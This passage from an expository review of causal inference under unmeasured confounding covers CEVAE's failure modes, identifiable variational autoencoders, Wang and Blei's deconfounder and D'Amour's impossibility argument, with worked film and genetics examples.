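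The number of latent dimensions matters too. When Rissanen and Marttinen added a very noisy third proxy and mixed it with the other two, a one-dimensional z mostly captured the noise, but a two-dimensional z gave the correct effect.

CEVAE failed in a more basic way when the data included near-duplicate proxies. In this simulation the true effect is 1. A regression without adjustment gives 1.24, and one that adjusts directly for the two proxies gives about 1.17. After Rissanen and Marttinen added a near-copy of each proxy, CEVAE's estimate converged to the same value as direct adjustment. The cause is the training objective, in which encoding a proxy more precisely improves its reconstruction but raises the divergence penalty. The penalty offsets the gain when the proxy appears once, but when it appears twice, the same code reconstructs both copies and the gain exceeds the penalty. For exact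 copies, the objective can grow without limit as z becomes a record of the proxies, errors included, so adjusting for z is no better than adjusting for the proxies.

Halving the weight on proxy reconstruction solved the problem because each proxy appeared twice. Much lower weights gave wrong estimates again, and a weight of zero gave the unadjusted estimate of 1.24. Real proxies overlap in less regular ways, so a researcher would not know which weight to use.

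Tests based on real data gave similar results. Rissanen and Marttinen hid one IHDP covariate, used the rest as proxies and generated larger samples with a separate autoencoder. The estimates again approached those from direct adjustment, and no weight reliably gave the right effect. When the proxies were mainly images of handwritten digits, the estimates had not settled after 500 passes through the data. A weight of 0.05 on the images gave almost exactly the right effect, but 0.1 and 0.01 did not. Repeated runs on the same 50,000 records drawn from the Twins data gave different estimates, and the runs with a slightly better fit were often less accurate.

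### Why a good fit does not settle the effect

The model is trained to reproduce the distribution of x, t and y, and models with different latent variables can do this equally well. Some differences are harmless, such as a rotation of z, which matrix factorisation also leaves undetermined. *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (Vollmer, Pfister and Weichwald, 2026) proves that adjusting for any one-to-one transformation of the confounder gives the same effect as adjusting for the confounder itself.

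The harmful differences concern how much of the association between treatment and outcome the model puts down to confounding. Suppose that one latent variable, z₁, already accounts for everything the proxies have in common. Among people with the same z₁, treatment has a variance of one, and each extra unit of treatment goes with one extra unit of outcome. A model could attribute all of this to an effect, τ. It could also include a second standard normal variable, z₂, that has no influence on the proxies but adds a·z₂ to the treatment and b·z₂ to the outcome. To match the observed association, the model then needs only

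τ + ab = 1

With a = b = 0 the effect is 1, and with a = b = 0.71 it is about 0.5. If the outcome is noisy enough, the remaining variances can be set so that both models give exactly the same distribution for the observed variables.

Rissanen and Marttinen produced this failure with a linear CEVAE that had one latent dimension too many. From a specially chosen starting point, training ended with one dimension reconstructing the proxies and the other partly reconstructing the treatment and outcome. The model's fit was indistinguishable from a correct model's, but its estimate of the treatment effect was wrong.

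This seldom happened from random starting points because of posterior collapse, in which training leaves some latent dimensions unused. If using a dimension improves reconstruction by less than it adds to the divergence penalty, the objective is higher when the encoder outputs the prior for everyone, so that dimension contains no information about the person. In the linear simulations, the neural-network CEVAEs with ten latent dimensions kept only one, which was the right number. When Rissanen and Marttinen prevented collapse in a ten-dimensional linear CEVAE by weakening the penalty early in training, the 20 runs fitted as well as the correct model but gave scattered estimates.

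Collapse is harmful when it removes the confounder itself. If either the treatment or the outcome no longer depends on z, the fitted model contains no confounding, and its estimate is the unadjusted association. This happened when the weight on the proxies was zero. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 proof by Wang and colleagues that posterior collapse occurs exactly when the latent variables are not identifiable. Researchers have therefore looked for autoencoders with identifiable latent variables.

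### Autoencoders with identifiable latent variables

A latent variable is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines it up to a simple transformation, such as a change of scale. Khemakhem and colleagues proved this in 2020 for autoencoders with an auxiliary variable, meaning an observed variable that changes the distribution of z. In *Towards Principled Causal Effect Estimation by Deep Identifiable Models*, Wu and Fukumizu (2021) adapt the theorem to treatment effects, with the covariates as the auxiliary variable. For normal distributions, the conditions are:

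- The coordinates of z are independent given the auxiliary variable, which determines their means and variances.
- The decoder is differentiable and one-to-one, so different values of z give different expected outputs.
- For n latent dimensions, there are 2n + 1 values of the auxiliary variable across which the means and variances change in sufficiently different ways.

The data then determine each coordinate of z up to a shift and rescaling. A rotation might leave the coordinates independent at one value of the auxiliary variable but would generally make them correlated at another. The varying prior thus rules out alternatives that a single standard normal prior allows.

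Kivva and colleagues showed in 2022 that an auxiliary variable is not always necessary. They assume that z comes from a mixture of normal distributions and that the decoder is one-to-one and piecewise linear, as many common networks are. The shape of the mixture then fixes z up to a linear transformation and a shift.

CEVAE relies on training to find a suitable latent variable, whereas these theorems rely on assumptions about how z varies and how it produces the measurements. They do not guarantee that z contains every confounder, so a variable that affects the treatment and outcome but is not reflected in the variables the decoder reconstructs can still bias the estimate.

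### Aiming at the outcome instead of the confounder

Wu and Fukumizu try to recover a prognostic score rather than the confounder itself. A prognostic score is a summary of the confounders and covariates that contains all their information about a potential outcome. If earnings equal some function of ability, region and family background plus independent noise, the value of that function is a prognostic score. It is a single number for each treatment value, however many confounders there are, and adjusting for it is enough to remove the confounding.

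Their model, Intact-VAE, has the form

p(y, z | x, t) = p(y | t, z) p(z | x)

It uses the covariates to predict z but does not reconstruct them, so duplicated proxies can't dominate the objective as they do in CEVAE.

The proof that Intact-VAE identifies the treatment effect assumes that the measured covariates include every confounder. It also assumes that the expected outcomes with and without treatment are one-to-one functions of the same score. For a single continuous outcome, this roughly means that ranking people by expected outcome gives the same order with treatment as without it, or exactly the reverse order. These two conditions replace CEVAE's assumption that the hidden confounder can be recovered. Wu and Fukumizu conjecture that the approach extends to hidden confounders and support this with experiments.

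In simulations with nonlinear outcomes, Intact-VAE had about the same error with a hidden confounder as CEVAE had without one. On the IHDP benchmark, its error for individual effects was 0.77, compared with 2.6 for CEVAE. A harder test used the attributes and connections of about 79,000 users of a social network. The hidden confounder was a user's age, district or joining date, and the true effect was 1. Unadjusted estimates ranged from 4.0 to 4.5. Intact-VAE reduced them to between 1.7 and 2.1, which removed roughly 70% to 80% of the bias but still overstated the effect by at least two-thirds.

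### Training as if treatment had been random

CEVAE fits its network for treated outcomes mostly to the kinds of people who tend to receive treatment, but then uses it to predict for everyone. Im, Cho and Razavian (2021), in *Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder with Uniform Treatment*, correct this imbalance by multiplying each person's term in the objective by

1 / ( 2 p(t | x) )

where p(t | x) is the estimated probability of the treatment that the person received. People with an unusual treatment for their covariates count for more, as if a coin toss had decided who was treated.

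On a version of the IHDP data with extra imbalance, the weights reduced the error in the average effect from 1.03 to 0.62, and the error in individual effects from 1.77 to 1.52. In simulations, CEVAE's error grew as treatment became more dependent on the confounder, while the weighted version's error did not.

The weights depend on the proxies, so they make treatment independent of the proxies but not of the confounder. The method therefore still needs CEVAE's assumption that z captures the confounder, and it also needs accurate treatment probabilities. Im and colleagues applied CEVAE and three weighted variants to the records of 16,978 patients to rank classes of medication by their estimated effect on recovery from Covid-19, and no class was in the top seven of all four rankings.

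### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Vollmer and colleagues tested CEVAE on data with a single proxy, which may have several components. If the proxy is one-dimensional and the model is linear and normal, there are seven unknown parameters but only six variances and covariances, so CEVAE cannot determine the effect. Their method, SPICE-Net, requires the researcher to know the distribution of the measurement noise, which supplies the missing information. It draws values of the confounder consistent with this noise and then adjusts for them.

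With 2,000 observations, SPICE-Net was more accurate than CEVAE in all four simulated designs and nearly as accurate as adjustment for the true confounder. The gap between SPICE-Net and CEVAE was smaller when the treatment was binary. In a design with exponential noise and a curved effect, CEVAE's median squared error was 2.87, compared with 16.16 and 58.18 for two kernel methods. Those methods assume that the treatment and confounder determine the outcome exactly, which was false in this design.

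Vollmer and colleagues also took measurements from a light tunnel, a laboratory device with known causal relationships. When the proxy was accurate, adjusting for it in a regression worked about as well as adjusting for the true confounder. With a noisier proxy, this adjustment became less accurate, and SPICE-Net did better than both it and CEVAE.

In *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding*, Jung (2026) ran simulations with 24,000 people and a true effect of 1, and found that CEVAE became less accurate as the number of proxy variables grew. Direct adjustment for all covariates and proxies was also biased. Jung's alternative method, which searches for a summary of some of the proxies that leaves the others unrelated to treatment, kept its error near zero. The simulations were unfavourable to CEVAE because some proxies influenced the treatment or one another,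 contrary to its factorisation, though real proxies may well do the same.

Even an identifiable model may recover the confounders only roughly. *Long-Term Individual Causal Effect Estimation via Identifiable Latent Representation Learning* (2025) reports a simulation in which two estimated latent variables each correlated at about 0.80 with the true confounder they represented. In the linear example from the previous section with ρ = 0.5, adjusting for a noisy measurement with this correlation would leave 43% of the bias. CEVAE did badly in another simulation from the same paper, with errors for average and individual effects ranging from 0.12 to 20.4 depending on the strength of confounding.

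Several recent methods reintroduce the kind of structure that CEVAE was designed to avoid. *Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning* (2026) assumes a categorical confounder and three sets of proxies that are independent given its value. *Coupling Generative Modeling and an Autoencoder with the Causal Bridge* (Meng, Chung and colleagues, 2025) keeps an autoencoder but requires separate proxies for the treatment and the outcome. *Causal Machine Learning for Multilevel Studies with Unmeasured Cluster-Level Covariates* (2026) considers confounders that members of a group share, such as the quality of a school. Its encoder infers them from the parts of treatment and outcome that the measured covariates don't explain, since these tend to be similar among pupils at the same school.

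## The deconfounder: inferring what many causes share

Matrix factorisation and CEVAE both need proxies, but the deconfounder infers the confounder from the causes alone. If several causes are correlated and none affects another, something they share must explain the correlation. The deconfounder estimates this shared variable and adjusts for it. Geneticists did much the same thing before Wang and Blei turned it into a general method in 2019.

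### Ancestry and gene expression

A genome-wide association study tests hundreds of thousands of genetic variants for association with a disease or trait. At each variant, a person has zero, one or two copies of the less common form. Ancestry can confound these tests because populations differ in how common the variants are and may also differ in disease risk for unrelated reasons, such as diet. A harmless variant that is more common in the higher-risk population will then be associated with the disease.

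Price, Patterson and colleagues, in *Principal components analysis corrects for stratification in genome-wide association studies* (2006), introduced a correction with three steps:

1. Apply principal component analysis to the table of people and variants. This gives each person a position on a few axes, which often correspond to ancestry.
2. Take the variant under test and the disease, and subtract from each the part that a linear regression on these axes predicts.
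3. Test whether the remainders are correlated.

The procedure is equivalent to including the axes as covariates in a regression. Price and colleagues simulated studies of 500 people with a disease and 500 without, drawn in different proportions from two populations. With 100,000 variants, the main axis correlated 99.9% with population membership. They then tested harmless variants with a frequency of 80% in one population and 20% in the other. At a threshold meant to give one false alarm in 10,000 tests, the uncorrected test flagged 85% of these variants, while the corrected test flagged them at the intended rate.

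The axes were equally accurate with samples of 100 and 1,000 people, but their accuracy depended on the number of variants. With fewer than 5,000 variants, the correction was incomplete for variants whose frequency differed this much, and very similar populations required 100,000.

Leek and Storey (2007), in *Capturing Heterogeneity in Gene Expression Studies by Surrogate Variable Analysis*, addressed a related problem in studies that measure the activity of thousands of genes in each tissue sample. If patients with a disease are older than the healthy controls, age can produce spurious differences in many genes. Surrogate variable analysis first removes the part of each gene's activity that is associated with the disease and finds patterns that many genes share in what remains. It then identifies the genes associated with each pattern and builds a surrogate variable from their original measurements,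 so the surrogate can still be correlated with the disease. The researcher then includes the surrogates as covariates.

In simulations with 1,000 genes and 20 samples, the surrogate had an average correlation of 0.95 with the hidden factor. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Gene expression meta-analysis in the prefrontal cortex*, a study of suicide risk. In these studies the many measurements are outcomes, while the deconfounder is for data where they are possible causes, like the genetic variants.

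### Why shared confounders leave a trace

Besides genre, Wang and Blei mention another hidden confounder in the film example, which is whether a film belongs to a series. Sequels bring back the same characters, and studios make them only when they expect a profit. *Multiple Causes* (Wang and Blei, 2019) gives a second example, in which the causes are foods and the outcome is body fat. Lifestyle is a confounder because people with healthy lifestyles choose different foods and also exercise more. Someone who eats broccoli and granola probably has a healthier lifestyle than someone who eats pizza and burgers, so a person's diet is evidence about the confounder.

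A hidden confounder can make the causes it affects correlated. Suppose that half of all films are action films, and that two action stars each appear in 20% of action films and 2% of other films, independently within each genre. Each star is then in 11% of all films. If their appearances were independent overall, they would appear together in 1.2% of films, but they do so in 2.0%. The excess disappears within each genre. With many such actors, a researcher without genre labels could discover from the cast lists that dividing films into two groups removes the correlations.

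Wang and Blei argue that if all the causes are independent of one another given a variable Z, as they are given the latent variable in a factor model, then Z captures every confounder the causes share. Suppose Z missed a confounder U that affects two or more of the causes. U would still vary among films with the same Z and make those causes rise and fall together, which contradicts their independence. The researcher does not have to know what the shared confounders are or how they affect the outcome. The argument does not cover a confounder that affects only one cause, because such a confounder creates no correlation among the causes.

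This reasoning is appealing because it concerns only the causes, which the researcher observes. The researcher can compare a model of the causes with data, but cannot test unconfoundedness because it involves potential outcomes.

### From the causes to an effect estimate

The deconfounder has four steps:

1. Fit a factor model to the causes, leaving out the outcome. Probabilistic principal component analysis suits continuous causes, and Poisson factorisation suits counts.
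2. Check the model by hiding some of each unit's causes and seeing how well it predicts them. If it does badly, try another model.
3. For each unit i, compute ẑᵢ = E(Zᵢ | aᵢ), the expected value of the latent variable given that unit's causes. This is the substitute confounder.
4. Fit a model f(a, z) that predicts the outcome from the causes and the substitute. A simple choice is f(a, z) = βᵀa + γᵀz.

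The estimated effect of changing the causes from a′ to a is then

(1/n) Σᵢ [ f(a, ẑᵢ) − f(a′, ẑᵢ) ]

which equals βᵀ(a − a′) in the linear model. Observed covariates can go into step 4 as well, and they should if they might be single-cause confounders.

CEVAE uses the outcome to infer its latent variable, but the deconfounder leaves the outcome out because Z might otherwise capture a mediator, a variable through which the causes affect the outcome. If a famous cast raises revenue partly by attracting press coverage, adjusting for coverage would remove part of the cast's effect from the estimate. Leaving the outcome out also lets a researcher fit the factor model to a larger dataset that lacks outcome data.

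In step 4, the researcher can replace ẑ with the reconstructed causes, the values the factor model predicts for each cause given ẑ. An actor's reconstructed cause is roughly the estimated probability of appearing in that kind of film, so it serves as a propensity score. The effect estimate then depends on how the actual cast differs from the predicted one. Wang and Blei compare these differences to an instrumental variable, which affects the treatment but is unrelated to the confounders.

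The ancestry correction of Price and colleagues fits this template, with principal component analysis as the factor model. Wang and Blei also count several other genetic methods as special cases, including models that describe each person as a mixture of ancestral populations.

Estimating Z uses some of the information in the causes, which leaves less for estimating their effects. The effect estimates therefore tend to vary more than those from an ordinary regression. If several factor models fit about equally well, Wang and Blei recommend the simplest. To express the remaining uncertainty about Z, they draw several values for each unit from its posterior distribution, repeat step 4 with each set and pool the results.

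### What the method assumes

Besides consistency, as defined earlier, the theory needs four conditions:

- No unobserved single-cause confounders: the researcher has measured every confounder that affects only one of the causes.
- No effects among the causes: changing one cause does not change another.
- A correct factor model: the fitted model reproduces the joint distribution of the causes.
- Pinpointing: the latent variable is an exact function of the observed causes, Z = f(A₁, …, A_m).

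Whether a confounder affects only one cause depends partly on which causes the dataset contains. For example, famous directors tend to work with a circle of capable actors and to make successful films. A director's reputation is a shared confounder if the dataset includes several of these actors, but if it includes only one, the reputation is a single-cause confounder and the method misses it. Wang and Blei consider the assumption of no single-cause confounders plausible for 100,000 genetic variants, since a confounder is unlikely to affect just one of them, but less plausible for recordings of a few neurons.

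The original formal statement requires each cause on its own to be independent of the potential outcomes given the observed covariates. Read literally, this also rules out confounding by genre, because knowing that a film has one particular action star helps predict how much it could earn. An appendix to the same paper gives a weaker version, which allows for another variable that makes each cause independent of the others.

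When causes affect one another, they can be correlated without a confounder, which undermines the argument. If one star agrees to a film only when another has signed, a factor model may capture the resulting correlation in a latent variable, and adjusting for that variable removes part of the effect the producer wants to study. In a reply to critics, Wang and Blei advise against using the deconfounder when causes affect one another, as in a time series.

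The factor model does not have to describe how the causes really arose, and Z does not have to correspond to genre or anything else with a name. Wang and Blei prove that some factor model always fits the causes perfectly. In a trivial case, Z copies the whole cast list. Given Z, every cause is then a constant, and constants are independent of one another. But films with the same Z also have the same cast, so comparing them cannot show the effect of changing the cast. A useful Z has to summarise the causes in far fewer dimensions.

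### Pinpointing with 3 causes and with 100

A factor model normally leaves some doubt about each unit's Z. Suppose that Z is a single normal variable with mean zero and variance 1, and that each cause equals Z plus independent normal noise, also with variance 1:

A_j = Z + ε_j

Precision is the reciprocal of variance, and in this model precisions add up. The prior contributes 1 and each of the m causes contributes 1, so the total is 1 + m. Given the causes, Z therefore has

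mean (A₁ + … + A_m) / (1 + m) and variance 1 / (1 + m)

With 3 causes, the variance is 0.25 and the typical error in Z is 0.5. With 100 causes, these fall to about 0.01 and 0.1. The variance approaches zero only as the number of causes grows without limit, so even a dataset with many causes pinpoints Z only approximately.

Like proxies, the causes also have to be informative. If each loading were 0.1 instead of 1, each cause would add only 0.01 to the precision, and even 100 causes would leave a variance of 0.5. More units would improve the estimates of the loadings but would not reduce this variance.

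A cast list can leave a film's genre uncertain. In the example with two action stars, a film with both is an action film with 99% probability, but a film with neither still has a 40% chance of being one.

The same arithmetic shows why a pinpointed substitute cannot contain a single-cause variable. Suppose a variable S with variance 1 affects only the first cause, so A₁ = Z + S + ε₁. Even if the other causes reveal Z exactly, the only evidence about S is one noisy reading, A₁ − Z, so the conditional variance of S stays at 0.5 however many causes there are. Wang and Blei prove a general version. The substitute therefore cannot pick up a mediator that depends on a single cause, but adding causes will not reveal a single-cause confounder either.

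The case for the deconfounder is strongest when only a few latent variables underlie very many causes, because the shared confounders are then nearly observed and few confounders are likely to affect just one cause.

### What Theorems 6, 7 and 8 identify

Pinpointing creates a problem for adjustment. To find the mean potential revenue of a cast, the adjustment formula uses that cast's mean revenue at every value of Z. But if Z is an exact function of the cast, each cast occurs at only one value of Z, so positivity fails for the full set of causes. The problem also appears in step 4 of the algorithm. In the example above, the substitute is proportional to the sum of the causes, so a linear regression on the substitute and all the causes has no unique solution without a further restriction, such as a penalty on large coefficients.

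Wang and Blei address this with three theorems, each of which restricts either the causal question or how the outcome can depend on Z. All three assume consistency, pinpointing and no unobserved single-cause confounders.

Theorem 6 identifies the average effect of changing all the causes, E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a′)]. It requires a separable outcome:

E[Y(a) | Z = z, X = x] = f₁(a, x) + f₂(z)

where X stands for the observed covariates. The confounder may raise or lower the outcome, but it may not alter the effects of the causes. The observed mean outcome must be separable in the same way, and all the functions must be smooth. In addition, the substitute must be a step function of the causes, constant within regions and changing only at their boundaries. This can happen when the causes are continuous and Z is discrete.

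Suppose, for example, that the doses of many drugs reveal whether a patient is severely ill. Severity is constant within the range of doses that only mildly ill patients receive and within the range that only severely ill patients receive, so differences in outcome within each range reflect the drugs. At the boundary between the ranges, the outcome jumps because severity changes. Adding up the slopes along a path from low to high doses, without the jump, gives the effect of the drugs. Casts are not continuous, so Wang and Blei instead require that there be two casts that differ in the same way as the pair of interest but share the same value of Z.

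Theorem 7 identifies the average effect of changing some of the causes, A₁ to A_k, while the others vary as they normally do. It could tell a producer how revenue would change on average if Meryl Streep and Sean Connery joined a film. The mean outcome with these causes set to a₁, …, a_k is

E[ E(Y | A₁ = a₁, …, A_k = a_k, Z, X) ]

where the outer expectation runs over Z and X. The condition is positivity for these k causes, which is compatible with pinpointing. With 100 causes, fixing one of them still allows Z to vary, because the other 99 can change. The theorem doesn't restrict the form of the outcome, but it does not cover a change to the whole cast. It is also the closest of the three to genetic practice. Its regression contains the substitute and the causes of interest but not the remaining causes, just as Price and colleagues test one variant at a time.

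Theorem 8 identifies E[Y(a′) | A = a], the mean outcome that units with causes a would have had with causes a′, provided that both sets of causes lead to the same substitute, f(a) = f(a′). If Z is genre, a producer can estimate what a James Bond film would have earned with the cast of a Bourne film, since both are spy films, but not with the cast of *The Shawshank Redemption*. The theorem requires neither positivity nor separability. If there are no other covariates, the answer is the mean revenue of films with cast a′, so the substitute only determines which casts are comparable.

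None of the theorems identifies the mean potential outcome for an arbitrary cast. D'Amour proved that this quantity is not identified in general. Wang and Blei see no contradiction, because their theorems concern other quantities and require further assumptions.

### The restatement of 2020

In *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, Wang and Blei (2020) reorganised the theory around the multi-cause separator. This is the smallest body of information (formally, a σ-algebra) that makes all the causes independent of one another without fully determining any of them.

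The definition requires the smallest Z that makes the causes conditionally independent, which excludes variables that affect only one cause. For example, an illness that keeps one actor out of a film affects only that actor's appearance, so Z can leave it out and the causes are still conditionally independent. The definition also requires that Z not fully determine any cause, which excludes the trivial solution in which Z is a copy of the cast list.

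The restatement makes two assumptions:

- Assumption 1: some multi-cause separator U, together with the observed covariates X, satisfies unconfoundedness. This is the new form of "no unobserved single-cause confounders", which Wang and Blei credit to Imai and Jiang. Since U cannot contain single-cause variables, X has to include any single-cause confounders.
- Assumption 2: a single function of the causes pinpoints every multi-cause separator.

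The theorem is that any multi-cause separator Z then satisfies unconfoundedness together with X. By Assumption 2, every separator equals f(A₁, …, A_m), so all separators are the same variable. By Assumption 1, at least one separator satisfies unconfoundedness, so the one the researcher finds must satisfy it too.

This version makes each assumption's role clearer. Independence among the causes helps the researcher find the separator, and pinpointing guarantees that it is unique. Assumption 1 includes the claim that this variable removes the confounding. The assumption involves the potential outcomes, so no amount of data on the causes can confirm it. The theorem also does not restore positivity, so estimating an effect still requires extra conditions like those in Theorems 6 to 8. Wang and Blei also used the restatement to answer counterexamples from Ogburn and colleagues, arguing that each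 one violates an assumption.

In *Multiple Causes*, Wang and Blei had already tried an approach that does not require the causes to pinpoint the substitute. They assume instead that some function of the causes has no effect on the outcome, though the researcher does not have to know which function. Some causes then serve as proxies when the researcher estimates the effects of others.

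## The case that recovering the confounder is not enough

The deconfounder uses the causes to infer the confounder, then estimates the effects of those same causes. D'Amour argued in 2019 that one set of variables cannot serve both purposes without further assumptions, however good the factor model. In that argument, the effect of setting all the causes remains undetermined when the factor model merely fits the causes, when the researcher knows the correct factor model, and even when the researcher also knows the confounder's value for every unit.

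### A linear model with a free parameter

D'Amour's linear example has one confounder U, m causes and an outcome, all normally distributed:

A = αU + ε_A

Y = βᵀA + γU + ε_Y

Here α holds the loadings of the causes on the confounder U, β holds the causes' effects on the outcome, and γ is U's effect on the outcome. The researcher wants to find β from the observed variances and covariances of the causes and the outcome. With many causes, these variances and covariances give more equations than unknowns, but they still don't determine β.

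The reason is that the scale of U is free. If we double every loading and halve the standard deviation of U, the causes have the same covariances as before. With γ held fixed, U now contributes less to the outcome, and a change in β can make up the difference. In general, we can replace α by cα and the variance σ² of U by σ²/c². The observed data then keep the same distribution if β becomes

β + Σ⁻¹α · γσ²(1 − 1/c)

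and the noise variance of the outcome changes to match. Σ is the covariance matrix of the causes, and any c is allowed that leaves the noise variance positive.

Fixing the variance of U at 1 by convention does not help, because γ is then free instead. In an invented example, three causes each equal U plus independent noise of variance 1, and all three have the same effect β. Every row of this table gives each cause a covariance of 6 with the outcome, and the outcome a variance of 43:

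| Effect of the confounder, γ | Effect of each cause, β | Noise variance of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 16 |
| 2 | 1 | 15 |
| 6 | 0 | 7 |
| 7 | −0.25 | 3.75 |

Normal variables with mean zero and equal covariances have equal distributions, so these four worlds cannot be distinguished with any amount of data. Any β between −0.5 and 3.5 is consistent with the data. In D'Amour's own numerical example, the range runs from effects with the wrong sign to effects nearly twice the true size. Assuming linearity is not enough because the expected value of U given the causes is also a linear function of the causes, which a regression cannot separate from their effects.

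Adding causes does not necessarily narrow the range. D'Amour considers a sequence of problems in which the loadings and the effects both shrink in proportion to 1/√m as the number of causes, m, grows, which keeps the variance of the outcome stable. Relative to the true effect, the range is then as wide with ten thousand causes as with ten. The causes never determine U exactly in this sequence, because each one provides less information about U as m grows.

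If the loadings stay at 1 as the number of causes grows, the causes determine U exactly in the limit, but the uncertainty about an effect can shrink or grow depending on which effect is being estimated. Suppose the invented example had 99 causes instead of three, with the same unexplained variance in the outcome. The data would then determine the effect of a single cause to within 0.4 in either direction, down from 2. But the effect of raising every cause by one unit would be uncertain by about 40 in either direction, up from 6.

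### A known factor model and one free cell

D'Amour's binary example avoids the undetermined scale of the factor model, which might be blamed for the failure in the linear example. The confounder U, the outcome and the three or more causes are all binary, and the causes are independent given U. If each cause is related to U, the distribution of the causes determines the whole factor model, except for which value of U gets which label.

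In terms of films, let U = 1 for action films and Y = 1 for films that make a profit. Suppose that 30% of all films are action films. Among films with a particular cast a, only 5% are action films and 60% make a profit. The researcher knows all three figures and wants P(Y = 1 | do(a)), the share of films that would make a profit if every film had cast a. The adjustment formula gives

P(Y = 1 | do(a)) = 0.7 · P(Y = 1 | U = 0, a) + 0.3 · P(Y = 1 | U = 1, a)

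To evaluate this, the researcher needs the profit rate in each genre. The following table describes the films with cast a:

| | No profit | Profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other films (U = 0) | 0.35 + q | 0.60 − q | 0.95 |
| Action films (U = 1) | 0.05 − q | q | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 |

The data and the factor model fix the totals but leave one cell free. This is q, the share of films that are both action films and profitable. Once we choose q, the other three cells follow. No cell can be negative, so q can be anything from 0 to 0.05, and

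P(Y = 1 | do(a)) = 0.7 · (0.60 − q)/0.95 + 0.3 · q/0.05

This equals 0.44 at q = 0 and 0.71 at q = 0.05. Every value in between fits the data equally well.

Of 1,000 films with this cast, 50 are action films and 600 made a profit, but the data don't show which 50 are the action films. All 50 action films may have made a profit, or none may have. Their profit rate matters because action films are only 5% of the films with this cast but would be 30% if every film had this cast.

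Adjusting for the substitute confounder cannot help, because all 1,000 films have the same cast and therefore the same substitute, 0.05. Each cast has its own table and its own q, so data on other casts do not help either, unless the researcher assumes some relation between the profit rates of different casts.

A flexible model will still produce an estimate. In a 2019 simulation with six causes and 15,000 observations, D'Amour fitted the binary model by maximum likelihood and added a weak penalty on the dependence between U and Y. By changing the penalty, D'Amour could move the estimate to any part of the allowed range. When the data also included two proxies for U, the penalty made almost no difference to the estimate.

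### Why better evidence about the confounder widens the range

Suppose that we keep the other figures and change only how much the cast reveals about genre. The formula then gives these ranges:

| Share of action films among films with cast a | Possible values of P(Y = 1 given do(a)) |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.53 to 0.65 |
| 5% | 0.44 to 0.71 |
| 1% | 0.42 to 0.72 |
| 99% | 0.18 to 0.88 |

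In the first row, the cast does not help predict genre. Films with this cast have the same mix of genres as all films, so their observed profit rate is the right answer. The range widens as the cast becomes a better predictor of genre. Its width approaches the share of all films that belong to the genre where the cast hardly ever appears, which is 0.3 if a film with this cast is almost certainly not an action film and 0.7 if it almost certainly is.

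This dilemma underlies D'Amour's impossibility theorem. The theorem assumes that U accounts for all the confounding, that the causes are independent given U, and that the researcher knows the joint distribution of U and the causes. It places no parametric restriction on how the outcome depends on U and the causes. Under these conditions, either confounding makes no difference and P(Y | do(A)) equals P(Y | A), or the data do not determine P(Y | do(A)).

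The proof considers two cases. If the causes leave some doubt about U, we can write the joint distribution as

P(U, A, Y) = P(A) · P(Y | A) · P(U | A) · c(Y, U | A)

The last factor, called a copula density, describes how the outcome and the confounder depend on each other among units with the same causes. It generalizes the free cell. The researcher knows the first three factors, but nothing restricts the fourth. One permitted choice is c = 1, which makes Y and U independent given the causes and implies that P(Y | do(A)) equals P(Y | A). In the film example, this corresponds to q = 0.03 and a profit rate of 0.60. If confounding does distort the association, the data are therefore consistent with both the true effect and an effect equal to the observed association.

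If the causes determine U exactly, the copula no longer matters, because U does not vary among units with the same causes. But positivity then fails, as it does with any pinpointed substitute. For example, with thousands of binary causes that are each more common when U = 1, the share of causes present reveals U. A researcher then observes each cast in only one genre. Without further assumptions, the profit rate in the other genre could be anything from 0 to 1. In the film example, when the cast rules out action films, this puts the cast's profit rate across both genres between 0.42 and 0.72.

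In *Comment*, a discussion of Wang and Blei's article, D'Amour (2019) relates this result to the deconfounder's assumptions. A good fit restricts the distribution of the observed data, and the absence of single-cause confounders restricts the factor model, but neither restricts the copula.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem covers joint interventions, which set every cause at once, and allows the outcome to depend on the causes and the confounder in any way. It does not rule out learning the effects of a few causes while the rest vary, or comparing casts within one genre, as in the deconfounder's Theorems 7 and 8. It also does not rule out identifying effects by restricting the outcome model or using additional variables such as proxies. Even within the theorem's scope, the answer for a particular set of causes can sometimes be determined, as in the first row of the table above.

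Wang and Blei reply that their theorems concern different quantities from D'Amour's. This is fair for Theorems 7 and 8, but Theorem 6 does concern joint interventions. They point out that Theorem 6 identifies a difference between two mean potential outcomes, while D'Amour considered the means themselves.

That distinction does not by itself give a unique answer. Suppose that a second cast has the same mix of genres as all films and makes a profit half the time, so its profit rate under intervention is exactly 0.50. The difference in that rate between cast a and this cast could still be anything from −0.06 to 0.21. The answer in Theorem 6 is unique only because the theorem also assumes additive effects and a step-function substitute.

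D'Amour considers such restrictions risky because they affect the part of the model that can't be checked against the data. They also make results look too certain, because the estimate converges to one value as the sample grows, even though other outcome models that fit equally well would converge to different ones. Wang and Blei had suggested that the posterior distribution of a deconfounder estimate would reveal a lack of identification by spreading over all the possible values. It can't do so if the outcome model excludes the competing explanations by assumption.

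More recent work on many causes relies on such restrictions. *Simultaneous Estimation of Multiple Treatment Effects from Observational Studies* (2025) repeats D'Amour's conclusion that the deconfounder does not guarantee identification, and instead assumes that only some of the causes affect the outcome. *Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning* proves that three causes can be enough when the confounder is categorical, but its theorem for this setting also requires the researcher to specify the form of the relationship between the causes and the outcome within each category. This is consistent with D'Amour's theorem, which applies only when the outcome model is unrestricted.

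### Variables that a substitute might absorb

D'Amour's theorem assumes that adjusting for the confounder would be enough if one could do it. In *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019) question whether a variable that makes the causes independent also removes the confounding. They point out that unconfoundedness is compatible with every distribution of the observed data, so a pattern among the causes cannot establish it.

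Their main worry is that the substitute may absorb variables that create bias. Some of these are colliders, variables affected by two others. Adjusting for a collider can make its causes correlated even if they were independent before. The table gives an invented film example for each kind of variable on their list.

| Variable | Film example | Result of adjusting for it |
|---|---|---|
| Link between two causes | Signing one star raises the budget, which attracts a second star and raises revenue | Removes part of the first star's effect |
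| Mediator of one cause | A star brings publicity, which raises revenue | Removes the part of the effect that works through publicity |
| Collider of one cause | A star's award nomination depends on being in the film and on the film's success | Distorts the link between the star and success |
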